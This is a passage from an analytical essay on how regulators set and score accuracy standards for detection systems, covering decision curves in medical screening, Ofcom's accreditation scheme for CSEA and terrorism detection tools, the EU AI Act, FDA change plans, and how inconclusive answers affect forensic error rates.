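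Every false positive in the experiment led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the participants knew that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The median patient accepted 4,250 false positives, and therefore eight or nine perforations, to find one more cancer. Taken literally, this exchange rate makes the scan pointless. The standard scan misses one cancer for about every 3,160 healthy people it clears, so anyone who accepts that rate should want everybody to have a colonoscopy. Most of the patients probably did not want this. About a third of the people who had refused to trade changed their minds when the researchers stressed the possible harms, so a certifier should be careful about taking an exchange rate from a single survey.

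### Certifying a range

Vickers and colleagues think investigators can evaluate a system without finding the correct t. They need only rule out the unreasonable values and check whether the system does well at all the others. In their example, a urologist reasons that nobody should have a prostate biopsy for a risk below 5%, since that is the ordinary risk for a man of 70 and the biopsy causes an infection about 4% of the time. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk was above 20%. Within this range, the new marker does worse than biopsying everyone when t is low and better when t is high. A statistical model that they also consider does better than both across the whole range, so doctors can use it without agreeing on t.

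Evidence about treatment can narrow the range further. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so t is 10%. If a better drug prevents 20%, t drops to 5%. An exchange rate, and any certificate based on it, can therefore go out of date when treatment improves.

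They would recommend a system only if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable t. Over a range from 2% to 20%, neither B nor C qualifies. But a certifier could approve B for uses where a "yes" leads to a cheap blood test and t is below 8%, and C for uses where a "yes" leads to a biopsy and t is higher. Where reasonable people differ as much as Boone's patients and professionals did, the method may not produce a verdict.

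The FDA's guidance is more permissive. The agency considers a device inherently unreasonable if the risks outweigh the benefits for all reasonable patients, and it recognizes that some patients will accept a high risk for a small benefit. That makes sense for an implant that each patient can discuss with a doctor and refuse, but the stricter rule seems better for a screening program or an automatic brake, where one cut-off applies to everybody.

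### Technical disputes

Averaging net benefit across a certifier's range of t is valid only under special assumptions, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Net benefit gives a detection the same weight at every t, while a related measure called Brier loss keeps the combined weight of the two kinds of error constant. The two measures pick the same system at any single t but can pick different ones when totalled across the range.

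Whether B or C comes out ahead depends on how their results at different values of t are combined. At a t of 2%, B leads by 309 detections per 100,000 people, and at 14%, C leads by 325, so adding the two puts C ahead. Brier loss in effect multiplies each lead by 1 − t, which reduces B's to 303 and C's to 280 and puts B ahead. Neither total is more correct unless somebody knows how often each t will apply, so it is safer to compare B and C at each value separately.

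Researchers also disagree about confidence limits. Vickers and colleagues argue that they matter little once the reasonable options have been identified, just as someone hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference might be due to chance. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty around every decision curve, the plot of net benefit against t. Certifiers have more reason than most readers to want this, because they get their data from companies that profit from approval, and withdrawing an approval is harder than changing buses.

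### Adoption

Medical researchers have widely adopted decision curves. The original paper had more than 1,000 citations by May 2019, and TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, refers to the method. But no regulator or health assessment body appears to require a minimum net benefit for approval. The FDA's reviewers use a worksheet and their judgment to weigh benefits and risks. In Britain, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* calls for more research on the software's accuracy and on its effects on doctors' decisions, the number of CT referrals, costs and the time to diagnosis. Net benefit is meant to summarize these effects, but measuring them directly is better when there is time and money to do it.

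Without an official rule for weighing one kind of error against another, developers will choose their own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards for the EU's AI Act to leave these value judgments largely to the companies that build the systems. One example from medicine is *Modeled Benefit of Individual Cancer Signal Origin Prediction for Multi-Cancer Early Detection*, a study of blood tests that look for many cancers at once. It takes 7% as the lowest positive predictive value at which a doctor would reasonably investigate a positive result, or about 13 false alarms for each cancer found. The study's code is in an online repository belonging to Grail, which sells such a test.

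A figure of 7% may well be reasonable, but a certifier should insist on seeing it before the trial, along with the targets for sensitivity and specificity. A company that waits for the results can pick the values of t at which its product has the higher net benefit on the decision curve and call those reasonable. Vickers and colleagues have seen researchers make a similar mistake innocently, by telling patients to use whichever values of t made the model look best.

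## The case for auditing the developer and monitoring the system

Pass marks, confidence limits, calibration scores and net benefit all depend on a test, and a test covers one version of a system on one set of cases. After the test, the developer updates the software, customers use it in new places, and people who want to evade it learn how. Some regulators therefore also examine how the developer gathered its data, chose its tests, secured its software and plans to handle faults. They also expect someone to monitor the system once it is in use.

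Aviation offers a strong precedent for auditing the developer. Nobody can confirm by testing that flight-control software fails only once in a billion hours, so regulators look closely at how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because engineers can trace flight software to written requirements but can't do the same for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Even so, an audit can reveal problems that a score of 97% would not, such as test images that were also in the training data, or a developer who tested ten versions and reported the best.

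### Britain's standards for scanning online content

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA content, the order can cover private messages. The Act requires accredited technology to meet "minimum standards of accuracy" but does not define accuracy. Ofcom advises on the standards, and a government minister, the Secretary of State, approves and publishes them.

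In its December 2024 consultation, Ofcom rejected overall accuracy as a measure because a product that finds no illegal content, like system A, can score highly. It also considered fixed minimums, such as 95% precision and 75% recall, and gave four reasons against them. At the time of accreditation, nobody knows which service will use a product or whether human moderators will check its results. Separate minimums for every combination of technology, content and setting would be complicated. A product might reach 75% precision on one dataset and much less on another. Finally, developers had never tested their products under comparable conditions, so they had no shared idea of what was good enough. A badly chosen minimum could therefore exclude every product or let in poor ones.

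The last two reasons are arguments for testing products on shared data before choosing a number, and Ofcom proposed something similar as a possible second stage after an audit. Ofcom or a contractor would run all products of one type, such as those that look for CSEA images, on the same data. To pass, a product would have to do well on F1, which combines precision and recall, and on at least one other measure. Ofcom suggested that doing well could mean either beating the 75th percentile of the products tested or coming within 10% of the best one.

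A relative standard can approve the best of a bad group. Ofcom illustrated the two definitions with seven imaginary products. One would wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts, but it passes under the second definition because it finds 98% of the illegal content and its F1 score is close to the best. Another would wrongly flag 11% and passes under the first definition on F1 and speed alone. In *The Information Commissioner's response to Ofcom's Consultation on Technology Notices*, the ICO, the data protection regulator, warned that a product could pass because of its ranking without performing to an objectively high standard, while a good product in a strong group could fail.

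Ofcom dropped this second stage from its advice to the government in May 2026. It "rejected mandatory independent testing for now", according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the final standards on September 4 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The scoring rules that follow come from Ofcom's draft, which the Secretary of State was free to change before publication.

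### How the scoring works

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) lists 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Applicants answer questions about each objective and send in evidence. An assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence falls short of that or appears misleading. The score for an objective or a principle is:

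score = 100 × points awarded ÷ (5 × number of questions)

The gap between 5 points for strong evidence and 1 for limited evidence is deliberate. An applicant with limited evidence on every question scores only 20. One with strong evidence on half the questions and limited evidence on the rest scores 60, and Ofcom used this case to set its original overall minimum.

| Minimum score out of 100 | December 2024 proposal | May 2026 draft |
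|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics objective | None | 80 |
| Each other objective | None | 40 |
| Each principle | 50 | 60 |
| Overall | 60 | 60 |

The overall score gives 30% of the weight to each of the first three principles and 10% to maintainability. In the 2024 proposal, a product that scored 50 on every principle would have scored 50 overall and failed, so the overall minimum mattered. In the May draft, a product that just passes each principle scores:

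0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 60

No product can pass all four principles and then fail overall. The last requirement therefore has no effect, and neither do the weights.

The 80 for performance metrics measures the quality of the developer's evidence, not the accuracy of the product. Suppose one developer commissions a large, independently verified study, broken down by language and type of content, which finds a false positive rate of 20%. Another measures a rate of 0.1% on a small and uniform set of images. Under the illustrative questions that Ofcom published with its advice, the first developer's evidence fits the description of a 5-point answer much better than the second's. An assessor could still mark the first developer down, because the objective requires results showing that the product can detect illegal content, and the developer must have used them to decide that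 the product is suitable for its intended setting. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum sensitivity, so the assessor would have no figure to cite.

Ofcom's sample has five questions on performance metrics, covering overall results, difficult cases, studies over time, different kinds of input and confidence scores. An applicant needs 20 of the 25 points to reach 80%. Four answers worth 5 points each are enough, even if the fifth gets zero. On the arithmetic alone, that zero could be for the first question, where the applicant must report the false positive rate, or for evidence that the assessor considered misleading. Ofcom calls the questions illustrative, so it can still close this gap, most simply by requiring applicants to pass some of them.

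A second gap is that a product could score 100 for fairness although nobody had checked whether it wrongly flags some groups more than others. The draft lets the assessor excuse developers from objectives they have a valid reason for being unable to address, and those objectives are left out of the score. Many developers cannot legally hold the illegal images that their products look for, so they could be excused from two of the three fairness objectives, those on bias and data processing. Their whole fairness score would then come from the third, which covers whether people can understand the product's decisions.

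### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

Cost was one reason. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in its first year, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. After that, it would cost £340,000 to £1.1 million a year with testing, compared with £146,000 to £628,000 without. Even with testing, the cost is not large for a scheme that could lead to the scanning of private messages.

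The legal difficulty is more serious because few organizations are legally allowed to handle images of child abuse. A testing body would need formal agreements with them and a highly secure place to run the software. The National Crime Agency thought that testing every product on the same real material could build trust, but asked who would supply and store it legally.

Ofcom also feared that expensive and complicated testing would deter developers from applying, since accreditation is voluntary. If no product is accredited, Ofcom can't order anyone to use one. In its impact assessment, it therefore aimed for standards "no higher than is necessary". It accepted, however, that if every applicant failed, it would probably be because no product was accurate enough. A regulator in this position has a conflict of interest, because strict standards could leave it unable to use its powers.

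Some respondents suggested a cheaper option, in which developers would run their own tests on named datasets or on data with a set proportion of illegal content. Ofcom replied that it could not easily tell whether a developer had run such a test honestly. This objection is sound, but it also applies to the audit, which relies on developers' own tests and on datasets they choose.

Ofcom's best argument is that the right error rate depends on the use. It plans to consider a product's false positive rate, and whether to test the product on a particular service, before issuing an order. Ofcom gave a similar answer to critics who wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment, saying it can judge this only once it knows which service will scan what. The ICO was not satisfied with leaving accuracy until later because, as it understood the law, nothing obliges Ofcom to assess an accredited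 product's accuracy again before issuing an order.

Ofcom could also deal with much of the uncertainty about how a product will be used during accreditation. Its sample application form asks what kind of content the product detects, what data it processes, and whether a human reviews all, some or none of what it flags. Ofcom could use the answers to set a strict maximum false positive rate for products that remove content automatically and a looser one for products whose results always go to a moderator. It would need only a handful of limits, rather than one for every possible combination of answers, and could accredit each product only for the uses whose limits it meets.

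### What the data protection regulator wanted

The ICO supported the four principles but worried about who would question the evidence. It pointed out that false positives could cause users to lose their accounts or be reported to the National Crime Agency. It believed a product with "well-documented but suboptimal performance" could get a better score than it deserved unless somebody independent examined the evidence properly. The ICO thought a thorough independent evaluation within the audit might make a separate round of testing unnecessary, but said it needed more detail to be sure.

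Ofcom accepted part of this. The May draft makes the false positive rate a compulsory metric, which the 2024 proposal did not, and its illustrative questions explain what the assessor would count as strong or limited evidence. To earn 5 points for overall performance, a developer needs independently verified results. That could bring back independent testing indirectly, but the developer would choose and pay the tester. A developer could also score only 1 point on that question and still reach 80 with full marks on the other four.

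Other respondents wanted the audit to fit how people build and use these products. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection software, argued that Ofcom could accredit a general technique, such as hash matching, which compares files with a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Ofcom chose to accredit individual products, which seems right because two products that use the same technique can have very different error rates. Cyacomb also worried that an audit would favor products that large services already use, and Ofcom changed some objectives so that new products can rely on tests. That was fair to new companies, but it means some accredited products may have no record in real use.

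### Europe's "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, without giving a figure, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Another article requires them to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This prevents them from choosing a target after seeing the results, but developers normally define the metrics and thresholds themselves.

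Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European standards bodies are drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. If the European Commission formally adopts it as a reference, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Companies will not have to use it, but most will probably want that protection.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices involved in deciding what accuracy is "appropriate": which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is acceptable. Each choice can decide which product passes, just as systems B and C can swap places when the metric or the base rate changes. Ofcom's draft requires the false positive rate, which settles only a small part of the first choice, and leaves the other three largely to developers. A standard requiring companies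 to document all four choices would help an auditor find a bad one, but the auditor would still need a basis for rejecting it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most systems and from August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late. Leaving standards bodies to set the numbers can therefore delay the law as well as weaken it.

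### Approving changes in advance

Software updates are a problem for any certificate. If a regulator reviews every update, developers may put off improvements, but if it reviews none, the product on sale may soon be very different from the one it approved. PUBLIC suggested tying a British accreditation to one version of a product and requiring a new one after a significant update, but Ofcom has postponed the decision until it sets up the scheme.

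The FDA has a more developed process for handling changes to a device. Congress confirmed in 2022 that the agency could approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

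For example, a company might plan to retrain an eye-screening system on photographs from a new camera. Its plan could require the company to test the update on 300 new patients with the disease and 1,000 without it, and to release it only if the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity stay above the values the FDA accepted for the original system. The company would also have to say where the patients will come from and how it will withdraw the update if something goes wrong.

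This is a much better use of process evidence than a score for documentation, because the procedure the FDA reviews includes a numerical test that an update can fail. The weakness is that the company runs the test and decides whether the update passed. An inspector can read the records later, but by then patients may have been using the new version for months. For the riskiest changes, the FDA could require an outside laboratory to hold the test data and report the result.

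### Watching a system in use

A change control plan covers changes that the company makes, but performance can also fall when the company changes nothing, for instance because a hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics and data sources people rely on, what should trigger a closer look, and how companies respond when performance drops. The request imposed no new duties. The FDA had already authorized hundreds of AI devices, so its need to ask suggests that nobody has a settled method.

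The main obstacle is that users rarely learn the right answer for every case. Suppose system B screens 100,000 people at a base rate of 1%. Doctors examine the 5,850 people it flags and find that 900 have the disease. They do not examine the 94,150 people it clears, 100 of whom are also sick. If B's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, doctors would find 800 sick people instead of 900. But they would also find 800 if B's sensitivity stayed at 90% and the disease became slightly rarer.

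To tell the two apart, somebody has to check people whom B cleared. Full examinations of a random 1,000 of them would find about one sick person if B's sensitivity was 90% and about two if it was 80%. The program would have to examine nearly 10,000 to have a good chance of noticing the difference. A service that scans for illegal images has the same problem, since moderators see what the software flags but rarely see what it misses.

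A hospital can easily track how often a system answers "yes", how often it rejects an image as unreadable, and how its scores are distributed. None of these is an error rate, but a sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate. A certifier could require continuous tracking of these measures and a check of a random sample of cleared cases every year or two, with the sample size fixed in advance. Without the check of cleared cases, monitoring would mostly track false alarms rather than missed cases.

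### Does good process predict good performance?

Experience in forensic science and diagnostics is discouraging. Training and professional standards did not establish how often forensic examiners were right, and audits of DNA laboratories do not measure how well the software performs. In 2020, companies were supposed to validate their own antibody tests, and some of those tests were very poor.

Audits are still useful despite these cases. Many of the antibody-test companies did little proper validation, and an audit would probably have caught some of them. A developer that never looked for errors in a particular language is unlikely to have fixed them, so missing evidence is a good reason to refuse approval. The presence of evidence is a much weaker reason to grant it, since a careful developer can thoroughly document its failure to solve a problem that is too hard for current technology.

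Nobody yet knows how closely the two are related for detection software. Ofcom is not aware of any other regulator that has tried to accredit such products. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and each accreditation another 4 to 9, so evidence from accredited products will not be available soon.

It also matters who does the audit. Most developers of high-risk systems in the EU may assess themselves. In the UK, Ofcom had not decided by May 2026 whether to carry out assessments itself or appoint someone else. Google wanted any outside assessor to show that it does not develop detection software or have links to companies that do. The National Crime Agency wanted safeguards against conflicts of interest, and consistent standards if Ofcom appoints more than one assessor.

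Ofcom could test the audit itself before relying on it. The ICO recommended stress tests to find out whether a weak product could pass or a good one fail, and saw no sign in the consultation that Ofcom had run any. Ofcom could take a dozen products whose error rates an independent laboratory had already measured, and give each product's application to several assessors who did not know those rates. If assessors gave the same application very different scores, or if the scores had little to do with the error rates, Ofcom would know that it could not use the audit in place of a performance test. This would be a black-box study of the auditors, like those PCAST demanded for fingerprint examiners. Terrorism content would be easier to start with, because the legal limits on holding it are looser than those on images of child abuse.

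## How to count a refusal to answer

The two-by-two table of right and wrong answers has no cell for a refusal to answer. Fingerprint examiners can call a comparison inconclusive, eye-screening software rejects blurred photographs, and a language model can reply that it doesn't know. None of them has a fixed error rate until someone decides how to count these refusals.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a fingerprint study by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, is a good example. It tested 156 examiners on crime-scene prints, each paired with a print from a search of the FBI's database. Each examiner received 100 pairs, 20 of which matched, but did not know the proportion. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) divide the 14,224 responses into 2,830 on matching pairs and 11,394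 on non-matching pairs. "No value" means the examiner thought the crime-scene print was too poor to use.

| Answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Wrong exclusions make up 4.2% of all responses to matching pairs, which is one possible miss rate. The rate rises to 4.2 ÷ (62.6 + 4.2), or about 6%, if responses that gave no answer are left out. Counting every matching pair that the examiner failed to identify as a miss gives about 37%. For false positives, the first two methods give 0.2% and 0.29%. About 30% of non-matching pairs did not end in an exclusion.

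A detective who wants to know how often examiners will fail to identify the right person needs the 37% figure, while a laboratory manager who wants to know how often they are wrong when they give a definite answer on a matching pair needs the 6% figure. Under a rule that allowed "no more than 5% misses" without specifying the denominator, these examiners would pass by the first method and fail by the other two.

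The false positive rate also depends heavily on who took part. Only about two dozen responses were false identifications, and one examiner made most of them. No two examiners made the same false identification, but for 15% of the wrong exclusions, another examiner made the same error. A second opinion therefore protects better against false identifications than against wrong exclusions.

### A refusal is a second cut-off

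*How to make better forensic decisions* points out that an examiner who can say "inconclusive" has two cut-offs instead of one. Suppose a system answers "yes" above system C's cut-off and "no" below system B's, and declines to answer in between. At a base rate of 1%, it gives these results.

| Answer | Have the disease (1,000) | Do not have it (99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | 495 |
| No answer | 400 | 4,455 |
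| No | 100 | 94,050 |

If refusals stay in the denominator but never count as errors, this system has B's false negative rate of 10% and C's false positive rate of 0.5%. It appears to beat both, but only because it gave no answer for 4,855 people, 400 of whom are sick.

The system's true performance depends on what happens to the people it refuses to classify. If the screening program sends them all to a specialist, a refusal works like a "yes" and the system is no better than B. If it sends them home, a refusal works like a "no" and the system is no better than C. Refusing is an improvement only if the program has a third option, such as a cheap repeat test. A certifier should find out what users will do after a refusal and count it accordingly.

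### The dispute over firearms

American firearms examiners mostly use a scale published by AFTE, their professional association. An examiner can report an identification, an elimination or one of three grades of inconclusive, or call the item unsuitable. Eliminations usually rest on class characteristics, such as caliber, which all guns of one design share. If those agree, the examiner can rely only on fine individual marks, and some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not allow an elimination on that basis without access to a gun. According to AFTE's guidelines, "many experienced examiners have never made such an elimination".

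Most non-matching pairs in the FBI's study of 173 firearms examiners ended without an answer. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, count 66% of responses to non-matching bullets as inconclusive or unsuitable, compared with 22% for matching ones. The examiners had some excuse. They often remarked that not having the gun, or not knowing how many shots separated the two specimens, made them more cautious about ruling out a match, according to the study's technical report, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021).

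With so many refusals, the false positive rate can vary widely depending on how they are counted. Luby and Kadane calculate it in four ways for two groups of examiners.

| How inconclusives count | Examiners who sometimes eliminated on individual marks | Examiners who never did |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Left out | 1.8% | 100% |
| As half an error | 29.8% | 50.2% |
| As errors | 58% | 100% |

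The figure for leaving them out is 100% because examiners in the second group never eliminated a non-matching bullet. The few conclusive answers they gave on such bullets were therefore all false identifications.

Published studies usually use the first method, which keeps inconclusives in the denominator without counting them as errors. The argument for it is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about where the bullet came from, so the answer can't be false. A crushed bullet may not carry enough marks for anyone to identify its source, and an examiner forced to choose would sometimes be wrong. In Texas, an examiner who guessed could also violate the state's professional code, which requires enough data for every conclusion.

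Critics reply that this method in effect treats inconclusives as correct. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, raised this objection to a study of handwriting examiners, who wrongly attributed two samples to one writer in 114 of 3,713 comparisons, or 3.1%. Without the inconclusives, the rate is 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not counted inconclusives as correct in their rates of correct answers, and that they had also reported the rate he preferred. Their arithmetic is sound, but a judge who hears "3.1% errors" will probably assume that the other 96.9% of answers were right.

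Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich went further in 2020, arguing that an examiner who declines to make a decision when the evidence contains enough information for one has made an error. They suggested that a panel of experts, or the consensus of the study's participants, could determine which comparisons should be called inconclusive. Their main concern is that examiners who know a refusal can never count against them can avoid the hardest comparisons, so the published error rate will describe only the easier ones. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that the main American provider of proficiency tests counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998, and apparently stopped partly because error rates in firearms tests were high.

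The incentive is a real problem, but setting the answer key by examiners' consensus is a poor way to fix it. Most examiners may call a pair of non-matching bullets inconclusive while a more skilled colleague correctly rules out the gun, and the colleague's answer would then be scored as an error.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, recalculated the results of several firearms studies by common methods. In some regions, inconclusives were notably more common for non-matching pairs than for matching ones, although the rates should be about equal if inconclusives depended only on the quality of the evidence. Rates also differed greatly between regions with different training. According to a summary by CSAFE, the forensic statistics center where they worked, the researchers proposed treating inconclusives as eliminations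 and calculating separate error rates for the examiner and for the whole process. The error rate was higher for the process than for the examiners.

### Bounding the error rate

Medicine has a simpler rule for unclear results. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA calls it inappropriate to discard them and recommends calculating the error rates twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues applied this rule to the FBI study's cartridge cases in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024).

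| Every inconclusive counts as | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| An identification | 51.4% | 1.76% |
| An elimination | 0.92% | 25.6% |

The two high figures come from different rows, so nobody should quote them together. The bottom row is the better guide if an inconclusive clears the suspect as fully as an elimination would. But Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may present inconclusives as evidence of guilt, and in those trials the top row is the better guide.

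Such a prosecutor would usually be wrong about which side the evidence favors. In the FBI study, examiners were inconclusive a third as often on matching bullets as on non-matching ones, so an inconclusive result favors the defendant by a factor of about three. In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, an inconclusive result favors the prosecution by a factor of 2.2. Nobody could learn either fact from an error rate that excludes inconclusive results.

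### Are the firearms studies valid at all?

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and concluded that all were invalid. The studies' treatment of inconclusives was only one reason. None calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, or showed that its guns, ammunition and examiners were typical of real cases. Their confidence intervals ignored that some guns produce more confusing marks than others. The FBI study reported an upper limit of 1.57% on the false positive rate for cartridge cases, but its cartridge cases came from only 37 guns. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that a limit allowing for differences between guns would be at least 18%.

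The 18% is a worst case and should not be read as an estimate. The review shows that examiners' error rate is unknown, not that it is high. That is still a serious finding, because the FBI's laboratory has told a court that such studies demonstrate "a very low false positive rate".

These studies also ignore another kind of refusal, the unanswered item. More than 30% of the data in the FBI study is missing because examiners dropped out or skipped items. Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that examiners who make more than their share of errors also skip more than their share of items. If so, the published error rates are too low even by the method most favorable to examiners. A certifier should ask how many cases the developer gave each participant and how many each participant returned.

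False negatives get less attention than false positives. Cuellar (2024), in *The Neglected Error*, reviewed the same 28 studies and found that only 45% reported both rates. Another 20% did not separate the two kinds of error, and the rest reported no errors or had none. She traces the neglect partly to the legal principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. But a wrong elimination can also help convict an innocent person. If the police have five possible guns and an examiner eliminates the one used in the crime, suspicion falls on the owners of the other four.

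A similar case occurred in Houston in 1995, when a jury convicted Nanon Williams of capital murder after an examiner testified that the fatal bullet was .25 caliber, like Williams's gun. The examiner said there was "no way in the world" that another man's .22 pistol had fired it. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* (2024) recounts that later tests proved the .22 had fired it. The examiner had decided the caliber of the deformed bullet without looking at it under a microscope. Few researchers have tested eliminations based on caliber because they look like common sense.

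### Dividing the blame for inconclusives

Luby and Kadane tried to break the deadlock by asking where inconclusives come from. They imagine two studies in which a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In one, two of the eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do, so the examiners are responsible. In the other, everybody agrees that the same one of four items is inconclusive, so the item is responsible. For a real study, they work out how much the rate of inconclusives varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item, and calculate:

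r = variance among examiners ÷ (variance among examiners + variance among items)

They count a fraction r of the inconclusive responses as failures and excuse the rest. For example, 20.7% of the responses to non-matching fingerprints in the 2011 study were inconclusive, and r was 0.20. That adds about 4.1 percentage points to an error rate of 0.1%, for a "failure rate" of 4.2%. The values below come from a statistical model that accounts for examiners having seen different items. The figures for bullets cover only the examiners who sometimes ruled out a gun based on individual marks.

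| Comparison | r | Reported error rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, matching | 0.07 | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, non-matching | 0.20 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, matching | 0.37 | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, non-matching | 0.87 | 0.8% | 50.7% |

The r values are more useful than the failure rates. Fingerprint examiners largely agreed about which prints were too hard, while the answer for a non-matching bullet depended mostly on the examiner. A laboratory could respond to the disagreement over bullets by writing clearer rules.

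The failure rate has two weaknesses as a measure of performance. If a whole profession needlessly refused the same cases, r would be zero and no refusal would count as a failure. The rate can also vary widely with the source of r. For the examiners who never eliminated on individual marks, the failure rate on non-matching bullets is 25.6% if r comes from the raw data and 99.5% if it comes from the model.

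Biedermann, in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?* (2026), welcomed the analysis but objected that it lets in "by the back door" the idea that an inconclusive can be an error. An inconclusive is something an examiner reports. The marks either come from the same source or they don't, so there is no third truth for an inconclusive to match or contradict. He would rather abandon the three answers and have examiners report how strongly the marks favor one source over another. The likelihood-ratio cost described earlier would then handle refusals automatically. An examiner who can't tell would report a ratio of 1, which the measure penalizes more than a good answer but much less than a confident mistake. But firearms examiners do not yet have well-tested ratios to report.

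### Publishing the whole table

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) that debating which error rate is right is a mistake. They point out that a method that always answers "inconclusive" has no false positives and no false negatives, just like a perfect method. They use two hypothetical methods to show that no pair of error rates can replace a full table of how often a method gives each of the three answers (positive, negative or inconclusive) under each of the two possible truths.

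| Method | Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Match | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First | No match | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second | Match | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Second | No match | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods have error rates of 1% in each direction. But the first is four times as likely to give an inconclusive result when the samples don't match as when they do, and the reverse is true for the second. A juror who hears only the error rates can't tell whether an inconclusive result is evidence for or against a match.

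Swofford and colleagues then separate two questions that the earlier dispute had treated as one. Method performance is how well the answers distinguish matching from non-matching pairs, which the table measures. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the written procedure. Suppose a procedure requires an identification when the examiner finds a set number of features in agreement, and forbids one otherwise. An examiner who finds enough but reports "inconclusive" has broken the procedure, though the report isn't false. An examiner who finds too few but reports an identification has also broken it, even if the identification is right. In both cases, the test results for the method don't apply, because the examiner used a different method.

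This gives Dror and Scurich much of what they wanted, since a laboratory can call an inconclusive answer unjustified without treating it as false. It works only if the procedure is specific enough that an examiner could violate it. AFTE's guidance describes a general process, and laboratories fill in the details differently. In the FBI study, when one examiner eliminated a non-matching bullet, a second examiner agreed only 39% of the time and usually said "inconclusive" instead.

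The Texas commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, adopted the NIST approach in 2024. It recommended that firearms reports include the table of truths and answers, filled in with data from the laboratory's own method, and a second table showing how often two examiners agree. It also told examiners not to cite error rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. According to *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations* (Reed, 2025), the commission has set up a working group to put these changes into practice, and one examiner warned its general counsel that the first steps would be difficult.

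The commission filled in some tables to show what a court would see. Houston's laboratory had slipped test items into its examiners' normal work. The examiners made no false identifications or eliminations, but they gave no answer for 31% of the matching pairs and 74% of the non-matching ones. In a national proficiency test, 19% of responses to non-matching bullets were false identifications when the guns were the same brand, and 0.4% when the brands differed. None of the 18 Texas participants made a false identification, though that is a small sample. A single table for all comparisons would have hidden the difference between same-brand and different-brand guns, so a laboratory needs separate tables for easy and hard comparisons.

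A table helps a juror, who only has to weigh one result, but a certifier has to say yes or no. The certifier could set a maximum for each kind of wrong answer and for the share of refusals, with separate limits for matching and non-matching pairs. The limit on refusals removes most of the incentive to avoid hard cases, and nobody has to decide whether an inconclusive answer is an error.

### Photographs that software cannot grade

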